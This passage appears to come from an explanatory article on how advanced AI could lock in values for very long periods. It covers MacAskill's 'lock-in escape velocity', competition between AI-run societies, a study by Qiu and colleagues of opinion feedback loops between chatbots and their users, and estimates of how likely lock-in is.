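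MacAskill answers that a ruler wouldn't need permanent security from the start. The leaders of a world government could hold power for 10 years and use that time to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" in his essay for Forethought.

At that rate, the leaders would need 17 successful steps to pass a million years. If each step had a 90 percent chance of success, their chance of completing all of them would be only about 17 percent. If the first step had a 10 percent chance of failure and each later step had half the risk of the one before, it would be about 81 percent. The idea works only if the leaders plan further ahead, become much better at staying in power, and keep wanting the same things.

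### Rivals that never go away

Karnofsky considers competition between societies less likely than the other causes to disappear with better technology, because governments run by digital minds could still attack and threaten one another. He suggests three ways competition might end anyway: the first country to develop advanced AI might gain a lead equivalent to several centuries of progress, the major powers might divide up the galaxy by treaty, or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack.

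MacAskill also emphasizes defence. In the past, castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage because attackers found ways around them. But if whoever settled a star system could hold it indefinitely, the first division of the stars might last. A reader commenting on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the essay, asked what would happen if several undying institutions had conflicting values, and thought natural selection among them might keep the future open.

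Selection might also make the future more predictable. Karnofsky thinks unlimited competition could fill the galaxy with the most ambitious, productive and aggressive beings, regardless of what anyone had wanted. If a well-informed observer could foresee this, it would count as lock-in under the uncertainty definition, even though nobody had chosen the resulting values.

### Feedback between chatbots and their users

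Values could also converge through ordinary use of AI. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which language models learn opinions from people and repeat them to users, who take them as independent confirmation. Developers then train new models on what those users say.

In their mathematical version, one language model and N − 1 users try to estimate some unknown quantity. Each user makes noisy measurements of it and also consults the model, which learns from all the users. Let λ₁ be the weight the model gives to each user's opinion, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the model's, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group is certain to settle on a false answer if

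(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

The left side is the factor by which an old opinion's influence is multiplied on each pass through the loop. At 1.1, an opinion counts nearly 14,000 times as much after 100 passes, so early errors overwhelm any new evidence. At 0.9, its influence falls almost to zero and the group finds the truth. With 100 users, the condition holds if the two weights both exceed 0.1. Qiu and colleagues caution that people trust a source less as the group behind it grows, so the condition may not hold even with millions of users.

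They also simulated 100 users with a small language model. The users began with a range of opinions on four questions from an online debating forum and repeatedly consulted an authority that summarized their views. In every case the users converged near one end of the scale. But the same model played both the users and the authority, and the users received no new evidence, so real people might behave quite differently.

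The real-world evidence comes from about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT over roughly a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. Each of three new versions coincided with a downward turn in the trend. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and do not know why variety dropped.

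A year of conversations can't show whether a loss of variety would last. The model also concerns facts, where measurements can in principle correct a mistake, and it is unclear what would correct a shared mistake about values. Still, the mechanism doesn't require a dictator or world government. If billions of people learned their opinions partly from a few AI systems, those systems would resemble the small elites whose customs whole societies copied, except that the copying could happen much faster. This could make values uniform without making them permanent, since the next version of an AI system might spread different ones.

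### From feasible to likely

*AGI and Lock-in* mainly argues that values could feasibly be made to last for millions of years, which leaves open whether anyone will do this. Perhaps hardly anyone would build an institution whose goals they could not later change. Or perhaps most people would agree about what is good after enough thought, in which case it would matter less who built such an institution.

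Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give one general reason to expect lock-in eventually. A society that remains open can still become locked in later, but a locked-in society doesn't reopen. If the chance of entering a permanent state were 0.1 percent a year, the chance of entering one within 5,000 years would be more than 99 percent. This assumes that permanent states are available and that the yearly chance doesn't dwindle, as it might if people guarded against them.

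MacAskill goes further and estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. The estimate depends heavily on AI arriving soon. In his summary for Forethought, he gives a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration of AI progress) will begin within ten years.

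Expected variance could fall by a third even if lock-in is improbable. Suppose events this century have a one-in-three chance of completely settling how good the future will be, and otherwise have no effect on it. The variance would fall to zero in the first case and stay the same in the second, so on average it would fall by a third. The expected fall would be the same if this century were certain to reduce the variance by a third without settling anything completely. MacAskill's figure is a personal judgement, and he says he isn't confident that the events behind it will occur.
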